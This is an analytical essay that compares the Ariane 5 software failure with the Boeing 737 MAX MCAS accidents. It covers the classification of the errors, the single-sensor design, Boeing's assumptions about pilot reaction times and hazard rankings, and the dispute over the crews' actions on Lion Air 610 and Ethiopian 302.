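| Testing | Nobody ran the SRI through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory |
| Project management | Reviews were inadequate, and code and documents were often inconsistent |

Nuseibeh considers all five claims valid. He adds that the professions in his list are partly a joke, because researchers made the claims and practitioners were much less eager to accept the blame.

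The board's description of the shutdown as fatal firmly supports the design interpretation. The board also named the unprotected conversion as a primary technical cause, but this supports the programming interpretation less than it seems to, because the programmers had not simply forgotten the conversion. Robert Baber, a software engineer, blamed the accident on a lack of attention to the conditions a conversion needs to work. Ladkin replied that the engineers had considered a range check for BH and rejected it for stated reasons.

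In *Risks of Risk Speculation* (orcmid, 2022), Dennis Hamilton goes further and argues that there was no bug, because the software did what its designers intended. He criticises a widely read university web page for attributing the explosion to "a simple overflow", an explanation the board never gave. But the board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software", so Hamilton is right only if "bug" means a coding error.

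Jézéquel and Meyer classify the failure as a reuse error. According to Ladkin, they did so by ruling out errors of management, design, implementation and testing. He objects that a system consists of requirements, a design and hardware, and reuse is none of these. Everyone agrees that the hardware worked, so the error must be in the requirements or the design. His objection is sound as a matter of classification, but "reuse" describes how the error came about. This is useful to know because a team writing new software for Ariane 5 would have had less reason to include in-flight alignment.

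Similarly, the missing tests explain why the project didn't find the error, but not how the error arose. Furniss, a journalist who covered the inquiry in 1996, attributed the loss to an Ariane 4 unit that was "untested for use in a new launch environment", but also reported the errors in its specification and design.

The evidence for a management failure is weaker. In the account Nuseibeh reports, nobody from outside the project helped review the specifications, code and supporting documents. The board recommended including outside participants in such reviews, but it also stated that external experts had been involved in the review process. It is therefore unclear how much of the problem was that outsiders were missing and how much was that those present could not find the relevant reasoning.

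Le Lann blames system engineering, the work of turning the needs of the whole rocket into specifications for its parts, rather than software engineering. He argues that programmers can decide how much room to give a variable used only inside a program, but system engineers have to supply the range of any variable that depends on something outside the computer, such as the rocket's velocity, because that range follows from physics. In his view, nobody gave the programmers a range for BH, so they could not be responsible for getting it wrong.

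The agreed omission of the trajectory fits this account well. The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the debate, calls Le Lann's argument "compelling", and Ladkin's own paper also favours a requirements error as the explanation. But Le Lann makes the software engineers sound more helpless than they were. The seven-variable analysis had identified BH as a risk, and partners at several levels had discussed whether to protect it. They could have requested the trajectory data they needed to decide. Le Lann also overstates his disagreement with the board when he says that its conclusions and recommendations deal almost exclusively with software. The board criticised the missing trajectory data and the incomplete system simulations, both system-engineering problems by his definition.

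A requirements error is the best single description of the failure, because it explains the unneeded function, the trajectory missing from the specification and much of the weakness in the equipment tests. It doesn't explain the 1992 decision to leave the real inertial reference systems (SRIs) out of the simulations. The simulation facility already had the trajectory, so engineers could have discovered the problem there by using real SRIs, even though the specification omitted the trajectory.

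Nuseibeh prefers to call the accident a failure of risk management. The project had two conflicting aims, to make the software robust and to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and the engineers settled the conflict by leaving some variables unprotected. He thinks this decision was correct at the time and became wrong when the requirements changed. Calling it correct is too generous, because the engineers had not fully understood why it was safe on Ariane 4. His point about changing requirements is more convincing. He argues that a team should review its risky decisions as a project changes, instead of assessing them once at the start. For BH, the Ariane 5 team would have needed to know that there was a decision to review, and nothing in the code indicated that there was.

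## How did MCAS change on its way to the 737 MAX?

Boeing changed both MCAS and the conditions in which it worked, whereas Ariane 5 used an almost unchanged inertial reference system on a different rocket. After the version on the 767-based tanker, Boeing designed one for the 737 MAX that acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended that version to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far. Both aircraft that crashed had the extended version.

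### Why the MAX needed MCAS

The 737 sits low because its design dates from the 1960s, when passengers more often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, hang 17 inches above the ground, compared with 29 inches on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines did not fit in that space, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher up.

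This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (AOA). The NTSB reports that the new engines and their redesigned nacelles (engine casings) pushed the nose up at high AOA and medium Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). A nacelle produces some lift when air meets it at a steep angle, and because the nacelles are ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, this lift raises the nose. That increases the AOA, which further increases the nacelles' lift. If the AOA becomes too high, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

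The problem appeared in a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, in which the pilot banks the aircraft and tightens the turn by pulling harder and harder on the control column. The FAA requires the column's resistance to change smoothly as the pilot pulls. On the MAX, pilots felt the resistance drop, which makes it easier to pull too far. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings to improve the airflow. These did not solve the problem, so Boeing added MCAS.

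The high-speed version of MCAS seems to have been there to give the control column the feel that the rules require. In a limited simulator session with MCAS inoperative, JATR members noted nothing unsafe in high-speed wind-up turns. Boeing also flew such turns without the Speed Trim System, the larger system to which MCAS belongs, and found nothing unsafe up to about 2g, or twice the force of normal gravity. These findings are milder than the common claim that the MAX was unstable without MCAS. Greg Travis, a software engineer and private pilot whom the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, calls it a "dynamically unstable airframe". The case is less clear near a stall at low speed, where the JATR wanted the FAA to examine how the aircraft behaves without such aids.

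### How MCAS worked

The horizontal tail of a 737 has two moving parts. Pilots move the elevator, a hinged surface along the back edge, by pushing or pulling the column. An electric motor slowly tilts the stabilizer, the much larger surface in front of the elevator. Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, which means setting it so that the nose stays where they want it without their having to hold the column.

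MCAS is software in the flight control computer that tilts the stabilizer without a command from the pilots. On the aircraft that Boeing delivered before the accidents, it worked as follows:

1. The computer checked that the autopilot was off and that the flaps, the panels that pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted.
2. It compared the reading from one AOA vane with a threshold that depended on the Mach number.
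3. If the reading was above the threshold, it tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees.
4. When the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, the computer began a new nose-down movement.

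In a real wind-up turn, this sequence works as Boeing intended. The tail pushes the nose down while the pilot is pulling it up, so the pilot has to pull harder and the column feels firm again. Once the pilot eases off and the angle of attack drops, the stabilizer returns to its earlier position.

If the vane is stuck at a high reading, the computer tilts the stabilizer when it shouldn't and never moves it back, because the reading never falls. The pilots have to undo the movement themselves, and releasing the trim switches starts the five-second wait before the computer moves the stabilizer again. The FAA (2020), in its review of the MAX before the aircraft returned to service, noted that a trim command "of any duration" had this effect. It also noted that each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of where the stabilizer already was.

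At 0.27 degrees per second, a full MCAS movement of 2.5 degrees takes about 9.3 seconds. The NTSB found similar times on the flight recorders, where the first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian one. But according to the JATR, the pilots' own switches moved the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, so cancelling a full MCAS movement took 12.5 seconds. If a pilot trims for only 6 seconds and lets go, the stabilizer recovers 1.2 degrees, and five seconds later MCAS adds another 2.5. The stabilizer is then 3.8 degrees from where it began, even though the pilot corrected in the right direction.

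The 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement, and the software set no limit on the total. When investigators tried MCAS in a simulator after the Lion Air crash, two activations that the pilot didn't counter made the control column too heavy to move.

Boeing had seen a version of this problem in flight in June 2016, when a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS kept cancelling his trim. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. The engineers who met to discuss it treated it as a nuisance in test flying and proposed raising the AOA threshold.

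### Three versions compared

The tanker is the US Air Force's KC-46A Pegasus, and most of the public detail about its MCAS comes from journalists. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure relied on articles in *Air Force Magazine* and the *Wall Street Journal* and on an Air Force media factsheet. The news site Quartz summarises the same *Wall Street Journal* article. The JATR did not list the differences, so its finding on the tanker supports these accounts only in general terms.

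The two MAX versions are better documented. The committee took the 0.6-degree figure from an internal Boeing requirements sheet of July 2015 and the 2.5-degree figure from a revision dated 30 March 2016. The description of the acceleration trigger in the high-speed version comes from a *New York Times* report.

| | KC-46 tanker (press and Air Force accounts) | MAX, high speed (before March 2016) | MAX, extended to low speed (as delivered) |
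|---|---|---|---|
| AOA sensors used | Two, compared with each other | One | One |
| Trigger | A tendency to pitch up; no thresholds published in these accounts | High AOA and high g-force, with flaps up and autopilot off | High AOA for the Mach number, with flaps up and autopilot off |
| Stabilizer authority | Limited, with one movement per activation; no figure given | Up to 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with repeats |
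| How pilots could override it | Pull back on the column | Trim switches to interrupt it, cutout switches to stop it | Trim switches to interrupt it, cutout switches to stop it |

The accounts of how pilots could override MCAS on the MAX describe the delivered version. Nothing in them suggests that the March 2016 change affected how pilots could do this, so the table gives the same entry for the MAX versions before and after the change.

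Boeing made that change because test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly as it approached a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the programme's two most senior managers approved a plan to deal with the problem, which included extending MCAS. According to the JATR, the older speed-trim function alone had not given the aircraft acceptable stall behaviour.

A larger movement makes aerodynamic sense at low speed, because the force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the same tilt produces about a quarter of the force, so 2.5 degrees of tilt has about the same effect as 0.6 degrees at twice the speed. Engineers might therefore have seen the new figure as the old function adjusted for slower flight, though this rough rule ignores changes in air density and the effects of approaching the speed of sound. The danger came from the change in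 the conditions that could activate the function.

### Why the single sensor mattered more after 2016

Both MAX versions used one AOA vane at a time, although the aircraft has two, one on each side of the nose. In the high-speed version, a false reading could not activate MCAS unless the aircraft also exceeded a certain g-force. An aircraft experiences 1g in straight and level flight and 2g in a level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees, which is far more than passengers normally feel. A stuck vane would therefore almost never have activated MCAS on an airline flight.

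The low-speed version had to work during a gentle approach to a stall, when the g-force stays close to 1g. The JATR describes the change as an extension to the "low-speed and 1g environment", and the NTSB's list of activation conditions for the delivered aircraft contains no g-force trigger. Without that trigger, MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack vane alone to detect an approaching stall.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a vane sticks at a high reading on 1 flight in 100,000, and that 1 flight in 1,000 includes a turn tight enough to exceed the g-force trigger. If the two are independent, the high-speed version would activate falsely on 1 flight in 100 million. Without the trigger, and with the same vane and failure rate, MCAS would activate falsely on almost every flight where the vane it was using stuck, or up to 1,000 times as often.

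Failures of the angle-of-attack (AOA) vane were a familiar problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other objects damaged AOA sensors on US aircraft. The count does not give a failure rate, since that would also require the number of flights.

The committee also reports that MCAS switched from one vane to the other on each flight. It can't always have switched, because the faulty left vane triggered MCAS on two consecutive Lion Air flights. Even with regular switching, a faulty vane would still have affected every other flight. The computer had to compare the two vanes to detect a fault.

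With only two vanes, the computer could not have determined which one was right, but it could have switched MCAS off when they disagreed. The pilots would then have lost some help in rare manoeuvres. Unlike Ariane 5 without its inertial reference system, the MAX could make an ordinary flight safely without MCAS.

In December 2015, before the 2016 change, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether there was some check. In June 2016, after the change, another engineer asked what would happen if the AOA reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting a week later considered a false high reading, but concluded that other systems would also be reacting to it, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that no redesign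 was necessary. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing had not rated a false activation as serious enough to require a second sensor, and that rating depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do.

### Old parts with new jobs

MCAS connected existing parts of the 737 in a new way, without adding any sensor, motor or control surface. The new connections changed what a fault in each of those parts could do.

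The AOA vane is the clearest case. The JATR notes that the MAX's AOA system was the same as the NG's. In the NG, a vane that read too high could cause a false stall warning and wrong airspeed and altitude displays, but the pilots kept control of the tail. In the MAX, the same fault could also make MCAS tilt the stabilizer.

MCAS also gave the stabilizer a new purpose. The stabilizer had previously relieved the force that pilots had to hold on the column, but MCAS used it to increase that force. The JATR says "the regulations never accounted for" this use. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevator may be unable to hold the nose up, even with the column pulled fully back. The JATR thought that a dedicated FAA review of the new use would probably have identified this danger.

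On earlier 737s, switches connected to the control column stop the electric trim when a pilot pushes or pulls against it. They work well against a runaway trim motor, since a pilot naturally pulls back when the plane's nose drops. But MCAS had to work in wind-up turns, when the pilot is pulling back. On the MAX, MCAS therefore kept running when pilots pulled back, as Quartz reports. Pilots might have relied on the protection from these switches without thinking about it, but it no longer applied to trim movements by MCAS.

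This meant that the runaway-stabilizer procedure, an existing checklist for a stabilizer that moves without being commanded, had to protect the aircraft against a false sensor reading that produced movements with pauses between them, as well as against a motor that would not stop. Boeing's engineers had not written the procedure for MCAS. Pilots following it hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, and set two cutout switches between their seats to "cutout". The switches disconnect the motor, which permanently stops MCAS from moving the stabilizer but also disables the pilots' own electric trim. The pilots must then move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder as the aircraft speeds up or moves further out of trim.

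A design memo from November 2012 shows a dedicated MCAS light that would have come on if the function failed to activate. Boeing later dropped it and used the existing "speed trim fail" light instead. Neither light would have helped much in the accidents, in which MCAS activated when it should not have.

### How far "reuse" is the right word

Boeing mainly took from the tanker the idea of having a computer tilt the stabilizer to push the nose down if it tends to rise too far. The JATR found that Boeing reused data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft, which suggests that more than the idea carried over, though the two functions were not necessarily alike. If the press accounts are right, three of the tanker's protections did not carry over to the MAX: the second sensor, the limit of one movement per activation, and the ability to override the function by pulling on the column.

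Quartz presents these as safeguards that Boeing simply left out. That may be true of the second sensor, since the MAX already had two vanes. It is less clearly true of the column override, which appears to conflict with what MCAS had to do in a wind-up turn, and Quartz does not explain how the tanker avoided this conflict. In either case, the tanker's record was weak evidence about the MAX, which took from it only a name, a general method and some confidence that the method was familiar, whereas Ariane 5 reused the software that had worked on Ariane 4.

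Boeing also described MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, which the NG already had. That system moves the stabilizer automatically when the aircraft's speed drifts from the speed the pilots trimmed it for. The description is technically correct because MCAS is part of the same system, but MCAS responds to a different measurement and moves the stabilizer faster. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the wording also had a commercial motive. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact", and the employees agreed to describe it externally as an addition to speed trim. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, accepted that Boeing had not hidden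 the function but argued that the company had played it down. The minutes are strong evidence for that argument, at least as it applies to the people at the meeting.

The term "reuse" best fits the step from the high-speed version of MCAS to the low-speed one, which took place entirely within the MAX programme. Boeing kept the function and its single sensor but moved them from rare, violent manoeuvres to the conditions of ordinary flight. Christopher Hart, who chaired the JATR, wrote that MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering what might happen when software designed for one situation was modified for another.

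A few hours after the managers approved the extension on 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was a fair description of the original high-speed version, but not of the extended one. The FAA official who granted the request did not know about the change, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

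## What did Boeing assume pilots would do, and what did they do?

Boeing could let a single AOA vane activate MCAS because it expected pilots to handle any false activation. Boeing assumed they would notice the stabilizer moving, trim the aircraft again and, if the movement continued, switch off the stabilizer's motor. On the first flight that crashed, the pilots re-trimmed for minutes but left the motor on. On the second, they switched the motor off while the aircraft was still out of trim.

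### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions in assessing the hazards of MCAS included these four:

1. Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Counteracting the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
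4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Section 25.672 of the federal aviation regulations covers automatic systems that help keep an aircraft stable. It requires the manufacturer to design them so that pilots can at least initially counteract certain failures, without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or overriding it with the normal controls. Boeing took this ability as given when judging how dangerous a failure would be, although the regulation makes it something the design has to achieve.

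The assumption about immediate action comes almost word for word from Advisory Circular 25-7C, the FAA's guide to certification flight tests. The guide uses the assumption to explain why testers can treat some heavy control forces as short-lived, but gives no evidence about how quickly airline pilots act.

The FAA also lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, but the manufacturer must show, among other things, that it has designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing used the same four assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, so it had not chosen them specifically for MCAS.

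### How the assumptions produced a "major" ranking

A functional hazard assessment lists the ways a function can fail and ranks each by its effect. The ranking then determines how rare the failure has to be. The industry's usual scale is roughly this:

| Ranking | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
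| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with possible serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The effect of a failure depends partly on how the pilots respond. Suppose a lift has an attendant who can press a stop button. An owner who assumes the attendant will always press it in time will expect a brake failure to cause only a delay, and may accept a brake that fails fairly often. But the same failure could kill people if the attendant is too slow.

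Boeing ranked a false MCAS activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft uses routinely. It told the NTSB that it chose this ranking because it assumed pilots would recognise the stabilizer's movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the movement was continuous, Boeing assumed they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

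These reasons apply better to a single MCAS activation than to a series of them. The Seattle Times reported that Boeing had expected pilots to counter MCAS by pulling back on the column (its account of the Indonesian report appears in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*). Events and later tests showed that pilots needed the cutout switches. MCAS also paused between movements, so a false activation was not continuous.

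The "major" ranking also meant that Boeing did not have to analyze the failure more rigorously, according to a conclusion AirInsight quotes from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators. One rigorous method is a fault tree, in which engineers start with a dangerous event and work back to its possible causes. A fault tree for false MCAS activation would have led Boeing's engineers to the AOA vane, and might have prompted them to ask what else a faulty vane does in the cockpit.

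The "major" ranking required a very high success rate from pilots. Suppose a false activation occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that "major" allows, and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew fails to respond properly. To keep such losses to one in a billion hours, crews would have to respond properly in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. By the method used earlier for the lift cable, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A handful of successful simulator sessions is therefore very weak evidence for a success rate that high, though the FAA did not ask for this calculation and no manufacturer could run so many trials.

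### The 1-in-1,000 credit

Outside the normal envelope, Boeing's safety assessment used the stricter ranking of "hazardous", which requires a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. The JATR questioned how Boeing reached that figure. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by 1 in 1,000, the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. With that credit, the system itself could fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000:

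1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Without the credit, it would have had to be 1,000 times more reliable.

The 1-in-1,000 figure comes from the same flight-test guide as the assumption about immediate action. In the JATR's view, its purpose there is to help testers choose which conditions to fly when they evaluate an aircraft's handling. Using it to show that a system meets its reliability target is not standard industry practice.

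Multiplying the two probabilities works only if the failure and the flight condition are independent, but a false MCAS activation pushes the nose down and can take the aircraft out of the normal envelope. To use invented figures, if the system fails once in 10,000 flight hours and half of those failures push the aircraft out of the envelope, both happen together about once in 20,000 hours, or 500 times as often as the multiplication gives.

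Both accidents, however, began in ordinary flight, where the "major" ranking applied, so the credit explains less about them than the ranking does.

### Four seconds of movement

Test pilots who introduce a fault on purpose know what is coming, so FAA guidance tells them to wait before correcting it, often allowing one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. The JATR found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction for test pilots into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

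MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. According to the JATR, the assessment assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of this size. But that is only 43% of a full command, which moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in about 9.3 seconds. If the pilot takes eight seconds to respond, the stabilizer has already moved 2.2 degrees, and by ten seconds it has moved the full 2.5.

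The reaction time mattered less in the original high-speed version. Its limit of 0.6 degrees meant that a single movement ended after 2.2 seconds, before a pilot taking four seconds would have responded at all. The software limited how far the stabilizer moved. In the extended version, only the pilot's response could keep a movement to about one degree. (A slow response could still be dangerous in either version, because an aircraft with its nose down keeps gaining speed.)

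Another test used an even smaller movement. The regulations require manufacturers to show that an aircraft remains controllable when it is out of trim, and Boeing did this with the stabilizer 0.6 degrees out of position. A full MCAS command moved the stabilizer more than four times as far. Boeing calculated the 0.6 degrees by multiplying three seconds by 0.2 degrees per second, the speed of the pilots' electric trim. The JATR noted that Boeing could have used the faster MCAS speed, which would have given 0.81 degrees.

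Boeing also had evidence that a slow response could be fatal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a pilot in one of Boeing's simulator tests took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and that Boeing recorded the result as catastrophic. Boeing's engineers therefore had reason to know that a delay of a few seconds could raise the ranking two levels, from "major" to "catastrophic".

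### When pilots re-trim only part of the way

The JATR reports that Boeing considered repeated activations and concluded that several were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. This reasoning holds if pilots do so every time.

If a pilot responds after four seconds, the stabilizer has moved 1.08 degrees, and reversing this takes 5.4 seconds with the trim switches. Five seconds later MCAS starts again, and the pilot responds the same way. The stabilizer never gets more than 1.08 degrees out of position, although the pilot spends more than a third of the time trimming.

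If the pilot lets each movement finish and then trims for eight seconds, he or she recovers 1.6 of the 2.5 degrees. This example uses the real aircraft's speeds, but the eight seconds are invented.

| MCAS command | Out of position after the command | Out of position after the pilot trims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° | 0.9° |
| 2 | 3.4° | 1.8° |
| 3 | 4.3° | 2.7° |
| 4 | 5.2° | 3.6° |
| 5 | 6.1° | 4.5° |

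The fifth command ends about 99 seconds after the first begins. By then the stabilizer is 6.1 degrees out of position, even though the pilot has reversed nearly two thirds of each earlier movement. A single cycle leaves an error of only 0.9 degrees, less than the 1.08 degrees in the four-second calculation. The danger comes from the error accumulating over repeated cycles. Boeing assumed that pilots would re-trim completely after each command, so no error would carry over and there was no need to add up the cycles.

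### What the simulator tests left out

Before Boeing settled on the ranking, it had pilots fly through a false MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as it would under an MCAS command. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. After the March 2016 extension, pilots repeated the assessment in a simulator with a moving cabin, and Boeing kept the ranking.

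Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever its cause. This meant it could use the same test for every fault that makes MCAS activate, but the test would leave out the other effects of each fault that pilots have to deal with. A false AOA reading, for example, also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. Boeing did not simulate any of these warnings, and the stabilizer safety report that the NTSB reviewed did not cover them.

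The Ariane engineers had made a similar choice when they simulated complete flights with a model in place of the real inertial reference systems. Both tests omitted the conditions that mattered most. Boeing's pilots responded to a moving stabilizer in an otherwise normal cockpit, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to notice it as the column shook and their instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude.

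The JATR identified two more differences between the tests and airline flying. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. Panel members who tried Boeing's engineering simulator also found that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the force needed to turn the real one. If Boeing used the same simulator for its hazard tests, the last step of the runaway-stabilizer procedure would have seemed easier than it was.

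### What the crews did on three flights

The details below come from the NTSB, which took them from the preliminary accident reports.

| | Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left AOA reading above the right | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Electric re-trimming | Countered several movements | Countered more than 20, but not the last few fully | Partly countered the first, fully countered the second |
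| Cutout switches | Off, on again, then off for the rest of the flight | Left on | Off while still out of trim, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

On the flight before the crash, the crew countered several movements before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain switched off the trim motor, and when he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once. This confirmed what was wrong, so he switched it off for good and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. Their response worked, but it was slower than Boeing had assumed. The captain then reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. The NTSB's list of what he reported doesn't include the automatic trimming, which would have been the most useful clue for the next crew.

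The crew of Lion Air 610 countered the first movements, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. MCAS waited five seconds after each correction, which left at most 13 seconds for the movement and the correction together. If the pilot fully reversed a typical movement, that movement lasted at most about 5.5 seconds and covered at most about 1.5 degrees.

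This rough estimate suggests that by then the pilots were usually interrupting MCAS well before its limit, only slightly later than Boeing had assumed. Slow reactions were therefore not the main problem for most of those six minutes. The pilots repeatedly responded to the control forces as Boeing had assumed they would, but they did not use the switches that would have made those responses unnecessary.

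On Ethiopian 302, the captain began to re-trim about three seconds after MCAS's first stabilizer movement ended, or about 12 seconds after it began, but he reversed only part of the movement. He fully reversed the second one, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and soon used them, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected their electric trim. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim commands, so the trim motor was probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the nose dropped.

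Each of the crews that crashed took one of the two main steps Boeing relied on. A safe recovery needed both, preferably with re-trimming first, because it is much easier while the motor still works. The JATR notes that Boeing's tests treated electric trim as the main way to stop a runaway stabilizer. But the main steps in the runaway-stabilizer procedure, as the NTSB lists them, don't include re-trimming electrically before using the cutout switches. A crew could follow the steps in order and end up, like the Ethiopian crew, with a heavy control column and no electric trim.

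The Ethiopian crew had guidance that the Lion Air crews lacked. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false AOA reading, with instructions to leave the switches in the cutout position. A lack of information about the fault therefore can't fully explain the second crash.

### How long pilots take to respond

According to the South China Morning Post, both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, whereas Boeing had assumed three. The JATR gives the assumed time as four seconds, but that includes one second for recognising the fault, which probably explains the difference. The NTSB describes the crews re-trimming after a movement lasting ten seconds, which is harder to reconcile with the eight-second figure, though the two sources may have started counting at different moments. On either count, the crews took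 at least twice as long as Boeing had assumed.

The JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time appears in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Pilots had less reason to do so as autopilots became more reliable. The guidance says that some faults take longer to notice than others. But a manufacturer has to justify its recognition time only if it assumes less than one second, so it can assume one second for a subtle fault without giving evidence.

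The available research suggests that pilots take longer to respond than the guidance assumes. The JATR cites several FAA studies in which pilots of small private aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Airline pilots have more training, so these studies are only a rough guide. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), a NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams, is more relevant because it tested working airline pilots. According to the JATR, they too took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

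None of these studies tested MCAS, so they don't establish a correct figure to replace four seconds. The JATR concluded that response times depend on the fault, the circumstances, the correction needed and the pilot. It recommended that manufacturers justify a response time for each failure, taking into account the failure's other effects in the cockpit.

The NTSB quotes FAA research from 1996, long before the MAX, which found that the variety of alerts after a major failure could make it hard to identify the original fault. It also compares the two accidents with the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognize that ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. A crew facing several warnings has to work out which one matters most before it can choose a procedure, and the four-second assumption leaves almost no time for that.

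### The dispute over the crews

Indonesian investigators attributed the first crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019), which also reported that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction. AirlineRatings adds pilot errors to the list and reports that the investigators wanted designs that a wider range of pilots could operate safely.

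The second crash was more disputed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause given in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The probable cause begins with "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", which the report attributes to the false AOA reading. The state news agency ENA (2022) reported that Ethiopia's transport minister said nothing had been wrong before take-off and the sensor had failed immediately afterwards.

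American and French investigators, who had both assisted the inquiry, objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew. When Ethiopia left the American comments out of the report, the NTSB published them (NTSB, 2022). The following month, it raised further concerns about several findings (NTSB, 2023). The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, wrote that the report "insufficiently addressed" operations and crew performance. In January 2023 it called for changes to the report, citing shortcomings in the crew's actions, "particularly in the first phase of the flight" (AIN, 2023). The BEA's one-line summary of the accident lists inappropriate crew actions alongside damage to the AOA sensor and the activation of MCAS.

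The stick shaker and the airspeed disagreement began while the flaps were still extended, before MCAS could activate, so the pilots had some time to deal with the unreliable airspeed first. How they managed their speed also affected how hard the manual trim wheel was to turn later.

Both sides had interests to protect, since Ethiopia was investigating an accident to its national airline and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing built the aircraft. The BEA's agreement makes the NTSB's criticism more credible, because France is a home of Boeing's main rival, Airbus, and had less obvious reason to shift blame away from Boeing. It is also hard to accuse the NTSB of ignoring Boeing's part, since it had criticised the company's assumptions about pilots in 2019. The American and French agencies are right that the Ethiopian report should have examined the crew's actions more fully.

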